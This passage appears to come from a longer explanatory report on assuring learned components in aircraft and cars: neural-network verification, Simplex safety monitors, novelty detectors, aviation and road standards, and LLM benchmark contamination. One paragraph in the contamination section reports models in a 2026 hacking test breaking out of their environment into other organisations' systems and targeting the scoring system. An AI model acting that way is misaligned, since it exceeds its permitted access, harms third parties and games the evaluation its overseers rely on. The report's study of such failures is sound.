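For the whole range, the method gives an upper limit of 3, which is too high to prove the property. The limit is loose because it adds the highest values of the two units, which occur at different positions. The verifier therefore splits the range at 0, where the units switch on and off. In each half, one unit is always zero, so the limits are exact. The output is at most 2, so the property holds. If the engineers had asked for a limit of 1.5, the verifier could have returned x = 1.8 as a counterexample.

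Splitting makes large networks hard to verify. A network with 300 ReLU units has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off units. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so any method will probably be impractically slow in the worst case. Typical cases can be much easier. The Reluplex verifier splits a unit only when other steps fail, and splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest. The best current tools use tighter limits than plain intervals and explore many splits in parallel on graphics processors.

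### Aircraft collision avoidance

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had worked out the right advice for each situation and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Because the table might be too large for certified aircraft computers, they trained 45 small networks, totalling less than 3 megabytes, to imitate it.

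Each of the 45 networks has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the two aircraft's speeds. The network scores five pieces of advice, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height determine which network to use.

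Developers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a simulation can't rule out errors between the situations it tries. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties that cover whole regions, including these:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 |
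| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks checked |
| If the separation in height is large, the advice is never a strong turn | Timed out on the one network checked |
| If the separation in height is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Refuted for the one network checked |

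The 35 refutations were harmless. They arose because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, which the researchers decided was acceptable, so the fault lay in the requirement. The refutation in the last row was a real error, because the network's advice differed from the table's. The developers planned to correct it by retraining the network, which would mean running the proofs again.

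The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours of computing. Nine years later, three tools each settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination. They proved 139 and refuted 47 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

Memorisation does no harm here, because even if a network had stored parts of the table, the proofs would still cover every input between the stored entries. But the proofs establish only the listed properties. Engineers could write those properties because each input has a clear physical meaning and the table defines the right advice.

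EASA and Collins Aerospace tried formal methods on a neural network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last. Maintenance staff on the ground use the estimate. Their joint 2023 study, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), demonstrated checks of the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but concluded that the tools need further development to handle larger models.

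Collins also supplied the competition with three networks that estimate remaining life. Some of the properties to be checked are "if-then" rules, which require the estimate to stay within an expected range when the sensor readings are within given ranges. Others require the estimate to move in the right direction when certain readings change. Seven tools settled all 62 queries, proving the property in 45 and refuting it in 17.

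### How large a network can verifiers handle?

The competition's winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had these results on some of the other tasks:

| Task | Parameters | Queries | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small images (vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

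A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16, with 138 million parameters, is more than 10,000 times larger than an ACAS Xu network, but some of its queries allowed only a single pixel to change. The transformers are nearly 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, but they contain operations that are harder to bound, and their benchmark excluded the easy queries. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks.

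Most of these queries concern *local robustness*. A network is locally robust at an image if its answer stays the same whenever each colour value changes by no more than a set amount. For one network trained to be easy to verify, the tool proved that 66.0% of test images kept their correct label when every value could change by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. The network's ordinary accuracy was 83.5%. Training for a stronger guarantee greatly reduced accuracy. A network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8 had an ordinary accuracy of only 57.2%, and the tool could prove robustness for 35.5% of images.

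Verifiers can also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample. The winner gave one, and the runner-up, which the AI coding assistant Claude Code wrote for its developers over two months, gave none. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, but that benchmark contains too few false properties to expose a faulty prover, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other tasks. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that another program can check.

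### What a proof of robustness leaves out

Local robustness measures how much a network's answers differ between similar inputs, so a network can be robust even when its answers are wrong. The storing learner in the braking example gives 28.57 m for every speed from 30 to 40 m/s. A verifier could prove that its answer at 35 m/s stays the same when the speed changes by up to 5 m/s, although that answer is 59 m too short. The formula learner would do worse on this test because the correct distance increases by about 5 m for each extra metre per second.

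A verifier given the requirement that the answer be at least v²/14 would quickly refute the storing learner. Nobody has a comparable formula for which images contain a pedestrian, so engineers testing a pedestrian detector have to start from a labelled photograph and require the same answer for images that differ slightly from it. If the network memorised its only photograph of a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume, a verifier may well prove that the answer is robust around that photograph, but the proof doesn't cover the next person in a costume. A verifier could equally well prove that a wrong answer is robust around a mislabelled photograph. This kind of check also misses shortcuts, such as relying on the snow behind a husky, because small pixel changes don't remove the snow.

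The regions are also tiny by everyday standards. In one competition task with a moving camera, the proofs cover movements such as a hundredth of a millimetre or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. The winning tool proved 93 of the task's 100 queries, but a camera on a moving car travels much further between one image and the next than these proofs cover.

Some researchers use a second network in place of the missing formula. They trained an image generator for a system that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that vary the surroundings. They joined it to the steering network, so the combined network has four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. The winning tool settled all 60 queries about whether the steering stays close to a simple approximation, proving 59 and refuting one. These proofs cover a wide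 range of positions, but only for images the generator can produce, which may not include a wet taxiway at dusk.

### Pairing a network with a monitor

Engineers can also limit the effects of a network's errors without proving the network safe. The Simplex architecture combines a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simpler safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each system. Flight control systems and spacecraft already use this architecture, according to *GURU* (2026).

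The monitor enforces a *safety envelope*, which is the set of situations from which the safe controller can still prevent an accident. In the braking example, a car is inside the envelope while its gap to a stationary obstacle is more than v²/14 + 5 metres. The learned planner controls the car within that limit, and the monitor takes over and brakes when the car reaches it. The monitor only has to compare the measured gap with a limit calculated from the measured speed, so engineers can write requirements for it, trace them to the code and test them in the conventional way.

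This guarantee doesn't depend on how well the planner generalises. If the planner memorised its training routes and fails on an unfamiliar road, the monitor still brakes at the same gap. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions for a proof. The monitor must never approve an unsafe action, the system must start inside the envelope, and the safe controller must always have an action that keeps it there. If these conditions hold, the chosen action is safe whatever the learned component proposes.

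They tested the idea in a driving simulator. The learned driver is a network that uses a camera and a *lidar*, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The monitor finds obstacles in the lidar data with a conventional geometric algorithm. To imitate a missed detection, the researchers recorded the learned driver on an empty road and replayed its actions with a parked obstacle present. They ran each combination ten times.

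| Driver | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle in the car's lane: routes completed | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| With a monitor | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| With a monitor that also uses learned lane detection | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The monitor stopped the car in ten runs that would otherwise have ended in a crash. Stopping interrupts service, but it is usually better than crashing. However, the monitor also stopped the car in nine of ten runs in which the obstacle was in the next lane and the learned driver would have passed it safely. The runs ended whenever the car stopped, so these figures probably overstate the loss of service. In a separate simulation, the monitor sent the obstacle's location to the planner so that it could choose another path, and the car completed 29 of 39 routes.

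### What a monitor needs

A monitor is useful only if the system has a safe fallback. A car can usually brake to a halt, although stopping in the fast lane of a motorway is dangerous. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its fallback has to be a complete controller that can keep it flying. The fallback must also differ from the component it replaces. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main concern with duplicated digital controls is a software fault common to every copy. Two copies of a network that memorised the same wrong label will probably both repeat it.

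The monitor also has to detect the danger, and conventional perception is limited. The lidar algorithm in *Synergistic Simplex* is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and its settings. Detection of low obstacles is therefore guaranteed only at short range, which limits the car's safe speed. If k is 0.01 and b is 0.1 m, for example, the algorithm is guaranteed to detect a child 1 m tall from 90 m away, so by the braking rule the car can safely travel at up to 34 m/s. For a person lying on the road, 0.3 m high, the range is 20 m and the safe speed is 14 m/s, or about 52 km/h.

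The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps into the road. Bansal and colleagues describe crossing traffic as an open problem.

The monitor that completed seven routes used the network's learned lane detection to decide which obstacles mattered. Bansal and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because faulty lane detection would be dangerous with or without the monitor, and because lane detection is independent of obstacle detection, meaning that neither output feeds into the other. They prove that the monitor still protects against a failure of obstacle detection alone. If both fail, it can protect less well than a monitor that ignores lanes. Two outputs that are independent in this sense could still fail from a common cause, such as an unfamiliar road surface, especially when they come from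 the same network.

A safety monitor can also raise false alarms. If it checks for danger ten times a second and wrongly brakes in one check out of 100,000, it will stop the car needlessly about once every three hours. Engineers can reduce false alarms by shrinking the safety margin or by giving the monitor more information, but that information often comes from learned perception.

Despite these drawbacks, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends verified envelopes as a practical complement to testing and proof, particularly where completely verifying a realistic system is infeasible.

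### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor, called a *novelty detector* or out-of-distribution detector, scores how much each of the network's inputs differs from the training data. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system can slow down, switch to a fallback or ask a person.

One common score is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far an input is from the average training example relative to the usual spread. When the input is a single number, the score is its difference from the mean divided by the standard deviation. The storing learner's training speeds are spread evenly from 0 to 20 m/s, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5.8. A threshold of 1.65 passes 95% of them. A speed of 35 m/s scores 4.3, so the detector would catch the storing learner's worst failures.

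The same score can also miss a gap in the data. If the training speeds had come only from 0 to 5 and from 15 to 20 m/s, the mean would still be 10. A speed of 10 m/s would then score zero, the score for the most familiar input possible, although every training speed was at least 5 m/s away.

For images, detectors usually apply such scores to *features*, the numbers that a network computes from the pixels. Other detectors look for the most similar image in a stored collection, or compare the image with the names of things outside the network's classes. Researchers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, then measure how many unfamiliar ones also pass. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) explains that researchers distinguish "far" test images, such as handwritten digits shown to a network trained on photographs, from "near" ones, which show new classes similar to the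 familiar ones. The 95% threshold is much too strict for a car, because at ten images a second, rejecting 5% of familiar images means a false alarm every two seconds on average.

A detector's good results on one kind of data often don't carry over to another. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compared detectors across 17 domains. Mahalanobis distance had the best average but failed badly on ImageNet. NegLabel, which uses names from outside the network's classes, had the best worst-case result but did poorly on CIFAR-100 and on handwritten digits. The best detector differed even between closely related datasets. An engineer therefore can't choose a detector from a published ranking and assume it will work on road scenes.

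Engineers could instead try to estimate, without labelling new data, how much accuracy a network loses under new conditions. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten methods for this on 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. The methods worked for some kinds of shift, such as artificial image damage, but none was reliable across the full variety of real shifts.

Even a perfect novelty detector would miss many shortcut failures, because a network can be wrong about a familiar input. In the pneumonia study, about two-thirds of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed no pneumonia. A new patient there with healthy lungs is a typical case, but a network that relies on the hospital will still rate the patient's risk too high. A real detector might also miss unfamiliar inputs. If it used the same features as the network that identified a traffic cone as a helicopter, it might score the cone as familiar for the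 same reason that the network misidentified it.

### Which functions suit each approach?

Formal proof works best when engineers understand a function's inputs and have an independent definition of the right answer. Collision-avoidance advice meets both conditions, as does the altitude function that imitates an existing algorithm. Bearing-life estimation partly meets them, because engineers know some rules that the estimate should obey. For a camera network, engineers can prove that slight sensor noise won't change particular answers, which is useful but falls far short of proving that the network recognises pedestrians.

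A monitor works when engineers can measure the danger without the learned component and a safe action is always available. Keeping a car away from stationary obstacles meets both conditions, but obeying traffic lights doesn't, because the monitor would have to recognise the lights itself. Novelty detectors are most useful where a false alarm does little harm, for example when a hospital can send an unusual X-ray to a radiologist.

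A separate monitor can only partly cover pedestrian detection. A lidar monitor can stop the car for somebody standing still in its lane, even if the network has never learned to recognise that person. It can't tell whether somebody at the kerb is about to step out. Engineers could make it slow the car for everyone at the kerb, but the car would then crawl through every busy street.

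## What evidence do safety standards and regulators now ask for?

Many learned functions have no complete proof of safety and no monitor that can catch all their errors, so regulators must decide what other evidence to accept. Aviation authorities have set out the most detailed demands. The European agency, EASA, began with general objectives for learned components, while the American FAA started from individual products.

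### EASA's learning assurance

EASA's central idea is *learning assurance*, which means that a developer plans and documents work to show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model meets its requirements, generalises and is robust enough. The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, sets out numbered objectives for this. EASA can apply them to a particular project as special conditions, though they aren't law. The paper covers AI that assists a person (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with one (Level 2).

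The process is called W-shaped because it adds a second V to the V model. In the first V, developers move from requirements to data to training, then verify the trained model. In the second, they convert the model into the version that will run on the aircraft, test that version, integrate it and check it against the original requirements.

The developer first defines the component's operational design domain as a list of parameters with ranges. For a camera that guides landings, these might include the weather, the time of year, the brightness and contrast of the image, and the blur that vibration causes. Specialists then review whether the list is complete and the ranges are right. This review is EASA's answer to Koopman and Wagner's objection that nobody can show such a list to be complete.

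The developer also writes requirements for where the data came from, how people labelled them, how accurate they are, and whether they are complete and representative of the domain. A reviewer applying these requirements would reject the storing learner in the braking example, without needing to test it or know how it works, because its data cover only half of its speed range. This check works because speed is on the list of parameters.

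EASA expects three separate datasets. Developers fit the model to the training set, use the *validation set* to choose between versions, and keep the test set for the final estimate. "Validation" here has little to do with what safety engineers mean by the word. For highly critical components, EASA expects strict independence between the sets. For less critical ones, it may accept some overlap between the test set and the other two. If a fifth of the test images were also in the training set and the network got all of those right, a true error rate of 5% would appear as 4%. Related images could distort the estimate more than identical ones, as the brain-scan studies found, so a limit on shared images would need to count neighbouring frames from the same landing.

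The concept paper lists removal among the permitted ways to treat outliers, which are data points far from the rest. An outlier may be a sensor fault, but it may also be the only photograph of an unusual situation. Feldman's long-tail argument suggests that removing such photographs will reduce the model's accuracy in those situations.

Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise the objectives for the model itself. The developer has to choose suitable performance measures and test the model against them on independent data that reflect real operation. The developer also has to show that the model still performs adequately under small disturbances and adverse conditions, and that converting it for the aircraft's computer doesn't degrade it. Engineers may, for instance, round 32-bit weights to 8 bits to save memory. Such compression can affect rare cases first, so the developer should compare the original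 and converted models on those cases separately.

Under Objective LM-04, applicants are asked to provide quantified generalisation bounds. An applicant might state, with 95% confidence, that the model's error rate on new cases is at most 2 percentage points above its error rate in training. This is an unusually direct demand for evidence about generalisation, but the MLEAP project found bounds for deep networks inconclusive. In practice, Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine theoretical analysis with extensive testing on varied and difficult data.

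EASA also asks for explanations of the model's behaviour for engineers and users, and for recordings from operation that help detect changes in conditions. Where nobody can fully explain the model, EASA expects additional safety measures.

### From guidance to European rules

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to EASA's summary, it contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and responds to the European Union's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) lists the proposal's main subjects as AI assurance, human factors and ethics. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the regulatory team at CAE, a flight-training company, describes the requirements as high-level and not tied to any particular technology.

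The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that the industry was still waiting for EASA's responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. It was planned for 2026, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now* (2025).

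The guidance has meanwhile moved ahead of the rules. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules and knowledge. It also explores Level 3, advanced automation, in which the human user may be far away or absent. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) accepted that requirements passed down from system to component may not fully describe what a learned component does. It said the focus should be on additional evidence, and that safety expectations cannot be lowered for AI.

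Article 10 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to use training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also look for gaps and biases in the data. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and developers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. An amendment in 2026 postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duties don't apply directly to aircraft and road vehicles, but the European Commission has to take them into account when it writes the rules for those sectors, which is why EASA designed its proposal around them.

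### The draft industry standard

Regulators usually set objectives and let industry standards describe how to meet them. For learned components in aviation, the standard will be ED-324, also called ARP6983. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International is writing it, with regulators taking part. The committee drew on ideas from outside aviation, including UL 4600 and AMLAS, which both appear below.

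*ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes the seventh draft of the standard of the same name. The draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and don't change afterwards. Developers can't use it for anything above design assurance level (DAL) C. It treats the model and the processing of its data as a single unit, the *machine learning constituent*, with its own requirements and verification. It leaves the existing standards for ordinary software and hardware in place.

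After a first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, the committee aimed to publish ED-324 in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, now with a target date of 31 December 2026, so developers have no finished standard to follow. The committee plans to publish supporting information, worked examples and an analysis of reinforcement learning in June 2027.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA was concerned the standard might come too late for its rulemaking, while the FAA objected that the draft puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the finished model.

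### The FAA's case-by-case route

In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA prefers existing methods unless they are clearly inadequate. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use, and starts with learned AI. When a developer proposes a particular function, the developer and the FAA record the agreed evidence in an *issue paper*.

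Collins Aerospace took this route with its cruise-altitude adviser, the DAL D network that replaces a slower algorithm. Collins first described the network's design, its intended operating conditions, and how engineers had collected the data and trained it. The company also supplied test results showing that the network met its accuracy and reliability requirements. The FAA then approved an issue paper on how such evidence could satisfy the existing regulations. The approval covers several of the FAA's technical standard orders, which set minimum performance for types of equipment. Although the network is one part of a larger program, the FAA treated it no more leniently.

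The work took more than a year. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that Kyle Ford of Collins told a conference panel that the function was deliberately modest and that "the goal was to test the certification path itself". The case shows that a developer can satisfy a regulator without a new standard. It is weak evidence that the same is possible for other functions, because here the old algorithm could supply the right answer for any input.

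For later applicants, the FAA has described the characteristics of a trained model for which it wants requirements and evidence. They include how closely the model matches its data, its expected prediction error and the confidence in that estimate, and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. The FAA also wants data that cover the whole domain of valid inputs, and an account of what the model does outside that domain. That account is the most likely of these to reveal a storing learner, which would give the same distance for every speed above 20 m/s.

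### Standards for road vehicles

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. But a pedestrian detector can miss someone even when its hardware and software work as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards under the name *safety of the intended functionality*.

ISO 21448 divides the situations a vehicle may meet into four groups, by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers look for conditions that could trigger a dangerous response, such as low sun or an overturned lorry, and then change the system or restrict its use until the known hazardous situations pose an acceptable risk. They also search for unknown hazardous situations, for example through long drives on varied roads, random combinations of conditions in simulation, and reports from vehicles in use. Each discovery moves a situation from unknown to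 known, but engineers can't learn from the standard how many remain unknown. They have to argue that the remaining risk is below a target, and for rare situations they face the shortage of miles that Kalra and Paddock described.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both standards to AI. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard.) Its main addition on data is to treat a dataset as a safety-related product with its own life cycle. Developers write requirements for the dataset, design and build it, check it, and maintain it after release. They also analyse how a fault in the data could lead to a dangerous output. For example, if the people labelling images for a pedestrian detector skip pedestrians behind parked cars, the network would learn to ignore those pedestrians, and a test set labelled by the same people would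 count the missed detections as correct.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, applies to the whole autonomous vehicle. Its main author was Philip Koopman, who wrote the 2016 critique with Wagner. It requires a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe, and an independent assessment of that argument, but it doesn't set a number of test miles or a pass mark. It includes long lists of hazards and common mistakes to prompt developers to deal with each item or justify leaving it out. Developers also have to choose measurements that would show, after release, that a claim in the safety case was false. For example, if the case claims that the vehicle almost never meets an object it can't classify, the developer has to count such encounters on the road. Developers can then add hazards they hadn't foreseen to the safety case, although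 sometimes only after a near miss or a crash.

### One claim in an assurance case

A safety case for a vehicle needs a section on each learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS), which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, gives a method for writing that section. The method has six stages, from the component's role in the system to its deployment, and includes a template for the argument at each stage.

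Suppose a developer claims that a detector finds at least 99% of pedestrians within 40 metres on rainy nights. To support this claim, the developer argues that 99% is enough for the whole car to be safe, that the data represent rainy nights, that the detector reaches 99% on data its developers never had, and that it still does so when running on the car's own computer.

Each step needs evidence. A hazard analysis justifies the 99% detection target. A report on the dataset shows how it varies in rainfall, street lighting, clothing and distance. AMLAS requires the test to use verification data that the development team has not used. If the network misses 10 of 2,000 pedestrians, each from a separate encounter, the miss rate is at most about 0.85% with 95% confidence, which meets the target. Engineers then repeat the test on the car's hardware.

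A reviewer can now challenge a particular step in the argument, for example by pointing out that the dataset report doesn't mention wheelchairs. AMLAS makes such gaps easier to find, but someone still has to think of the missing case.

### Which demands would expose memorisation or a shortcut?

The documents overlap a good deal. Their main requirements differ in what they could reveal about a network that has memorised training cases or learned a shortcut.

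| Demand | Could it expose harmful memorisation? | Could it expose a shortcut? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent test data | Yes, if related cases stay together when developers divide the data | Only if the test data lack the shortcut |
| Complete and representative data | Yes, where the gap is in a listed condition | Only if somebody has listed the feature |
| Generalisation bound | Yes, if it raises average error noticeably | No |
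| Robustness to small changes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Explanations for engineers | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Search for unknown hazardous situations | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Monitoring after release | Yes, but after the error | Yes, but after the error |
| Plans, data records and version control | No | No |

The pneumonia network shows that a developer could meet most of these demands with a network that still relies on a shortcut. It was tested on new patients, and a developer could also have used the tens of thousands of X-rays to calculate a narrow margin of error, and recorded where every image came from. All of that evidence would have been accurate, but the network would still have done worse at the Indiana hospitals. Requiring data from additional hospitals would have exposed the problem. Requiring pneumonia to be equally common at each training hospital would also have exposed it, but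 whoever wrote that requirement would have to suspect the shortcut already.

Other checks depend on the records in the last row, though the records don't test the network themselves. A developer needs to know which flight each frame came from to keep all the frames from one flight in the same dataset. After an accident, investigators need to know which data produced the installed version.

Other process evidence is close to circular. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) assessed a network that reads airport signs against the ordinary software objectives for DAL C. It treated the trained network as the software's low-level requirements, so the code on the aircraft meets those requirements if it reproduces the network, including anything the network has memorised or got wrong. Only the network's test on images checks whether the network itself is right. The study did not resolve a problem affecting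 the traceability objectives, and it found no relevant measure of test coverage.

### What the cap on assurance level concedes

EASA's guidance and the draft ED-324 both exclude levels A and B for now. SAE International and EUROCAE present this limit as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. A comparison with the usual failure targets for large aircraft may explain why the limit excludes those two levels. The last column uses the 3/n rule.

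| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Usual target, failures per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion |

A hundred units running continuously could complete 300,000 hours in about four months, but 30 million hours would take them 34 years. These targets apply to failures of aircraft systems, and software standards don't assign failure rates to programs. For conventional software at levels A and B, engineers rely on requirements, readable code and structural coverage to support claims that testing can't establish. They can't rely on those methods in the same way for a network, and learning assurance can't yet replace them for the most dangerous failures, so the cap roughly limits networks to uses where testing could provide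 most of the evidence.

Networks can still be used in critical systems despite the cap. Existing practice can allow a Level C part in a function whose failure would be catastrophic, provided that an independent, conventional part meets Level A. The conventional part then provides the stronger evidence, as a monitor does.

Researchers are looking for a way past the cap. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study that the FAA sponsored but that isn't FAA policy, examines a hypothetical system that uses cameras to keep an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. Its safety argument rests on three properties. *Intent* means that the specified behaviour is the behaviour people need, *correctness* means that the system behaves as specified, and *innocuity* means that anything else in the system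 does no unacceptable harm. A shortcut is a failure of innocuity, and is the hardest of the three kinds of failure to rule out because it shares its weights with the useful behaviour. Paul and colleagues consider the results promising but say that the approach needs further work.

Road-vehicle standards have no equivalent cap, and driverless taxis already depend on learned perception in situations where a mistake can kill someone. Their makers can collect evidence from hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and a car can usually stop when something goes wrong.

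### Is this evidence enough?

Ford thinks engineers don't need to "reinvent assurance" and can verify a function by its behaviour and its effect on system safety, whether or not it contains a network. Collins freezes its networks after training, so the same input always gives the same output. At the same panel, Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi company Joby Aviation said that only three functions in its autonomy software use machine learning. He said such functions need safeguards that detect a fault and switch to a safe mode, and that proving the training data fully represent the conditions of use is hard but manageable.

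This argument works well for simple functions with limited consequences. If a network has only a few inputs and a reference algorithm, and a pilot makes the decision, a hidden failure is unlikely to cause harm. But a network that always gives the same output for the same input can still be wrong. The storing learner, for example, is perfectly repeatable but gives the wrong output every time at motorway speeds.

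Critics also point to a gap between the objectives and the methods for meeting them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* notes that regulators give no guidance on which tools and methods developers should use, and little help with turning assumptions about the whole system's operation into requirements for learning. Objective LM-04 is the clearest example, because it requires a number that nobody can yet calculate usefully for many deep networks. Two developers could meet the same objective with evidence of very different strength, and a reviewer would have no agreed way to compare them.

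The critics have the stronger case on perception. A developer of a runway-sign reader can follow every step of the W-shaped process, keep its test flights separate from its training data and report a low error rate. The network may still misread a sign half covered in snow if none of the experts thought to include snow.

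## Does memorisation also undermine the testing of large language models?

The developer of a runway-sign reader knows which flights supplied its training images and can keep other flights back for testing. Developers of large language models have much less control because they train on text from much of the public web, which also contains many of the standard tests, called *benchmarks*. *Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A contaminated model may answer from memory, so its score can overstate how well it would do on new questions.

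### Why a test set is hard to keep separate

In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) describe five ways information about test answers can reach a model. They argue that the obvious remedy, writing new questions and keeping them private, prevents only direct contamination.

| Type | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The training data contain the question, perhaps reworded or translated | Keep the questions private |
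| Derivative | A private medical question comes from a published case report, and the report is in the training data | Check the sources, or ask questions that combine several of them |
| Temporal | A question asks the model to predict a discovery that scientists made before the training data end | Ask about outcomes that nobody knew at that date |
| Distributional | The question is new but follows a template that is common in the training data | Change names, numbers and irrelevant details, and compare scores |
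| Acquired | The model finds the answer during the test, for example on the web | Isolate the model and review a record of its actions |

Acquired contamination mainly affects *agents*, models that can use tools such as a web browser. Isolating the test environment can also fail. In July 2026, models taking a test of hacking skills, with some safety settings deliberately relaxed, broke out of their test environment and into other organisations' systems. The operator first said the models had reached an answer key, but independent investigators concluded that the models were targeting the scoring system.

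Test reports rarely give readers enough information to rule all this out. Angulo and colleagues had two reviewers examine 41 documents that report or describe model evaluations, and none addressed all five types. The two reviewers often disagreed on individual judgements, so the study's more detailed percentages are less reliable.

### Searching the training data

The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data, but few developers publish theirs. Olmo 3's developers do. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched a 1% sample of the data from its main training phase and all the data from later phases, about 260 gigabytes altogether. One of the later datasets contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Olmo's developers had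 reported results. The developers have since corrected this.

The researchers also looked for *semantic duplicates*, which are training items that differ in wording from a test question but teach a model how to solve it. For example, a test question might ask for a program that flattens a nested list, and the training data might contain such a program with different variable names. For each question, they found the most similar training items and asked a language model which were duplicates. Every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. Developers usually remove test questions from training data by searching for shared strings of words or characters, but none of the standard filters removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

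Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect on scores by training Olmo 3 further on copies of half the questions in a benchmark, then testing it on both halves.

| Benchmark | Training items | Gain on the half used for training | Gain on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | Exact or reworded copies | About 20 points | About 20 points |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 11.5 points | 6.5 points |
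| MBPP | Exact copies | 17 points | 9 points |
| MBPP | Reworded copies | 2 points | 7 points |

Holding back half of a benchmark doesn't provide an independent test, because training on one half also raises scores on the other. These gains mostly didn't extend to related benchmarks, so the model seems to have learned something specific to each benchmark. Even when duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, which the researchers estimate is a realistic rate, scores on unseen MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 points.

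The comparison with related benchmarks is fairly weak, though. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the benchmark chosen for comparison with MuSR, where guessing gives about 24%, so the test might have been too hard to show a real improvement in reasoning. The training items also included worked solutions written by a stronger model, which may have taught Olmo 3 some useful skills.

### Asking the model to fill in the gaps

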